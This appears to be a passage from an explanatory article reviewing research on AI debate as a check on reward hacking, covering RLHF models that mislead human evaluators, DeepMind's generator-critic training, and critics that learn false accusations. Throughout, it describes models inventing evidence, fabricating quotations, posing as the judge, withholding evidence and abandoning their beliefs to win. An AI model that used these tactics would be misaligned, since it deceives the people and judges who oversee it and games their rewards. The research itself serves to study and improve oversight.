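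The training made answers more convincing without making them more accurate. Wen and colleagues also looked at problems the model got wrong both before and after training. The rate at which people accepted the wrong answers rose by 24.1% for the story questions and 18.3% for the code.

The model's wrong answers resembled those of human liars, although nobody had told it to mislead. Some used cherry-picked evidence, like a dishonest consultant's, or invented evidence, like the quiz persuader's claim to have read Darwin's letters. Others contained arguments that were consistent but untrue, or subtle errors about cause and effect. The model's code also became harder to read, which makes flaws harder to find.

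This evidence is now much weaker than it first looked. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original claim. The list of tactics may therefore reflect a badly broken reward rather than what a model usually learns from human approval.

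### A generator and a critic

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found that judges became more accurate when debaters trained against copies of themselves. Their experiment assigned some debaters to wrong answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind let the model choose its own answer, as the original debate proposal intended.

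The model served as both generator and critic. The generator wrote a solution to a competition mathematics problem, and the critic wrote a critique of it. A weaker AI judge then read both and decided whether the generator's final answer was correct. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

The judge voted eight times on each solution. The generator's reward was the share of votes it won, and the critic's was the remaining share. If the generator won six votes, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The critic earned nothing for admitting that a solution was correct, so when the generator was right, the critic could win only by misleading the judge.

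For comparison, the researchers trained a generator without a critic, and it learned judge hacking. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It used authoritative language, skipped steps and declared problems flawed. It also inserted comments that seemed to come from the judge or a critic. This happened in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

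With a critic, the generator still took shortcuts and occasionally claimed that a problem was flawed, but the other tricks didn't become established. Its accuracy rose more slowly but then stayed near its peak. The table shows the highest accuracy on problems the model hadn't trained on.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge with a critic | 74.7% |
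| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

The last row is roughly the best that any judge could achieve, since a judge can at most reward exactly the correct answers. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 0.45.

The gain was only about two percentage points. Accuracy didn't fall again, which is more useful than the gain itself because developers who don't know the correct answers can't tell when to stop training. The statistics are less certain than they look because the analysis treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent and included only one training run with known answers.

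Other remedies failed. When the judge compared two solutions side by side, the generator learned to hack the judge even faster. Making the generator write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, and it still later started hacking the judge.

It is still unclear whether the critic has to learn. In preliminary tests, critics that didn't learn were no better than having no critic. But Kenton and colleagues cite work by Gould and others (2026) in which a critic helped and optimizing it added little further benefit. Gould and others selected the best of many attempts instead of training the model, which may explain the difference.

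### What the critic learned

Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. Sometimes it pointed out steps that the generator had skipped. At other times it quibbled over the wording of the problem, such as whether the numbers could be complex. This won it a few of the judge's votes but seldom a majority.

Telling the critic to be honest made no lasting difference. One version of its instructions said that its first duty was to the truth and told it to confirm correct solutions. Another told it to present the strongest evidence against the solution or, if it found no mistake, to point the judge to the part that most needed checking. The critic ended up behaving the same way under both versions, because the reward for winning outweighed the instructions.

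The critic became much less honest when the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning step by step and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. It then made up quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem. The judge had the solution and could have checked. Verified quotes would have exposed the made-up ones, but not invented mathematical errors.

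When the generator could reply, the weak judge again paid more attention to the mathematics, and the generator became nearly as accurate as it had been with the standard judge and no reply. But the debate did not become more honest, since the generator's replies also contained words in capital letters and accusations against the critic.

The researchers accept a critic that lies because they discard its speeches after training and keep only the generator's ability to produce good first answers. In the team's own account of the work, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. Justice White gave a similar reason for letting lawyers confuse truthful witnesses, which was that it forces the other side to prove its case.

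The comparison works only while the judge can recognise a good case. If false criticism wins as often against correct solutions as against wrong ones, training doesn't reward the generator for being correct. Brown-Cohen and Kenton admit that the critic's attempts to sway the judge with bold type and claims of "catastrophic" flaws don't inspire confidence.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

In early runs without a word limit, the critiques grew longer until the critic won on almost every problem, and the generator's accuracy collapsed. If the critic wins every time, the generator gets zero reward for both right and wrong answers, so the reward no longer favors right answers.

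AI judges tend to favour longer arguments, even when the arguments are worse. In 2024, Khan and colleagues asked debaters for speeches of 100, 200 or 300 words and found that the longer ones persuaded an AI judge more. Human judges may favour length too, but the detective-story debates couldn't establish this.

The DeepMind researchers therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and subtracted points in proportion to any excess. The critic could still reason privately at any length. All three limits stopped it from dominating, although at 150 words it became more aggressive and sometimes gained the advantage. The generator reached similar accuracy under each limit, and its accuracy stayed stable even at 150 words.

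A word limit restricts honest critics more than dishonest ones. Someone can allege a fatal flaw in ten words, but explaining a subtle one may take several hundred. An honest critic may then have to leave out the explanation that would have convinced the judge. Kenton and colleagues consider this a serious drawback and want protocols that allow longer explanations without letting the critic win by writing more.

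Recognizing the correct answer is also not enough to persuade a judge of it. In a separate test, the researchers used the correct answers to train the critic, and it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. But when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were either too inconsistent for the critic to learn from or too hard to change.

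### Critics that attacked correct answers

Wells and others (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time, and their critics learned to make false criticisms that the judge accepted. The generator's accuracy still rose during training, but the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critics used strong, emotional language to call good solutions incomplete or wrong. In a longer version, the critic learned to agree with the solution at first and then attack it in the last turn, when the generator could no longer reply.

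Kenton and colleagues attribute the different outcome mainly to the difficulty of the problems. The model that Wells and others used could already solve most of their problems, so they made the task harder by limiting how much it could write while reasoning. If the generator is right 95% of the time, a critic can honestly object to the answer in only one solution in 20, compared with about one in four at the 75% accuracy of the DeepMind experiment.

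The judges and the length of the critiques also differed. Wells and others used a judge with 8 billion parameters for debaters with 30 billion, and their critics could write several hundred words. The DeepMind judge was roughly as good at the problems as the generator was at the start of training. Length may matter more than Kenton and colleagues suggest, since their critic also took over the debate when its length wasn't limited. The judge's weakness can't be the whole explanation, because the critics Wells and others trained learned the same behaviour, though more slowly, when the judge was the same model as the debaters. Neither team compared easy problems with hard ones, so it is still unclear how much difficulty mattered.

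In both experiments, critics learned to make false accusations when the judge was weak, but the generator could still improve. The results differ on whether the judge stays reliable during training.

### Critics that are free to agree

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let critics call an answer right or wrong. The tasks were programming problems and visual logic puzzles, and the models were not trained to win. When these critics made mistakes, they mostly endorsed wrong answers instead of inventing objections to correct ones. This suggests that the false accusations in the training experiments came largely from rewarding the critic only for winning.

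Adding a critic raised the judge's score in three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. The increases ranged from 7 to 16 points on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong answers. The critic made no difference in the other two pairings.

In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when a critic was present. One judge worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. With a critic present, this judge summarised the critic's claims as if they were testimony.

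A dishonest critic would do the most harm when the judge is this trusting. The critics in these experiments were at least trying to be right, so the judge's trust did little damage.

Adding rebuttals left the verdict unchanged in 94–99% of debates. In a later update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky and colleagues added mathematics problems and concluded that debate helps once the judge is capable enough. The original study had only five pairings, so the conditions under which debate helps are still a hypothesis. The finding about rebuttals may not apply to trained critics, since the DeepMind generator's replies did help a weak judge resist false criticism.

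### Do models argue better for what they believe?

Debate depends on lies being harder to defend than the truth. In most experiments, the "dishonest" debater is the one arguing for the wrong answer, but it may believe that answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tried to separate lying from being wrong. They repeatedly asked four AI models about moral dilemmas and other matters of opinion, varying the wording. They kept the 145 questions on which every model gave consistent answers and treated those answers as the model's beliefs.

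All four models won more debates when they argued for what they believed. But when another AI model compared the arguments without being told what the debaters believed, it rated those that went against the debater's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. These arguments also cited more evidence and attacked the opponent more. Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing against one's beliefs may take more effort and so produce more elaborate arguments, as lying does in people, but they doubt that AI models work the same way.

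A simpler explanation may be that the judge already agreed with the debaters. The judge chose the same side of a given question about 78–86% of the time, whoever was arguing. If its opinions resembled the debaters', a debater arguing for its own belief would often have been on the side the judge already favoured. The study didn't measure the judge's beliefs, so it can't rule this out and is only weak evidence that lies are harder to defend.

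The models also abandoned their beliefs to win. When they chose a side after reading a description of a judge who would disagree with them, they often switched to the judge's side. Without the description, they rarely switched. This could be a very effective form of deception for a debater that picks its own answer, since it can choose whichever wrong answer the judge already finds plausible.

When debaters took turns, the second speaker won more often in nearly all pairings. In the detective-story debates, however, speaking first seemed to help when the judges were human. The effect of speaking order may depend on the judge or the format, so it is safest to have both sides speak at the same time.

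### What carries over from human liars

Withholding evidence transfers best from human to AI debaters. It works because the judge can't see what is missing, whether a person or an AI left it out. Exploiting an ambiguous question also works for both, as long as the judge doesn't notice that the question has two readings.

People prefer paltering (misleading with true statements) to outright lies. This preference doesn't seem to carry over to AI debaters, at least once training rewards winning. The trained critics made plainly false statements when the judge was too weak to catch them. This makes them easier to expose than a careful human liar, if someone checks their claims.

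Training can also remove deception that doesn't earn reward. Unlike a human liar, who usually has a fixed case to defend, a trained model keeps whatever behavior is rewarded. In one test, Kenton and colleagues told the generator to give wrong answers. At first, its reasoning contained unexplained leaps, and it sometimes revealed its plan. During training, it learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, because correct answers won more votes. They also gave a critic similar instructions to mislead a weak judge, and it kept inventing errors throughout training because the judge kept believing they were real.

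A model may also learn a trick that works on the judge from a few questions and then use it on all the others. When the DeepMind researchers used known correct answers to reward the model, it scored much better on its training problems than on new ones. When an AI judge gave the reward, the difference was much smaller. The researchers suggest that a judge has the same weaknesses on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific to each problem.

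All of these training experiments used AI judges, so they can't show which tactics a model would learn if people were the judges. Posing as the judge probably wouldn't fool a person for long. Withholding evidence already fools people, and training against human judges would reward a model for getting better at it.
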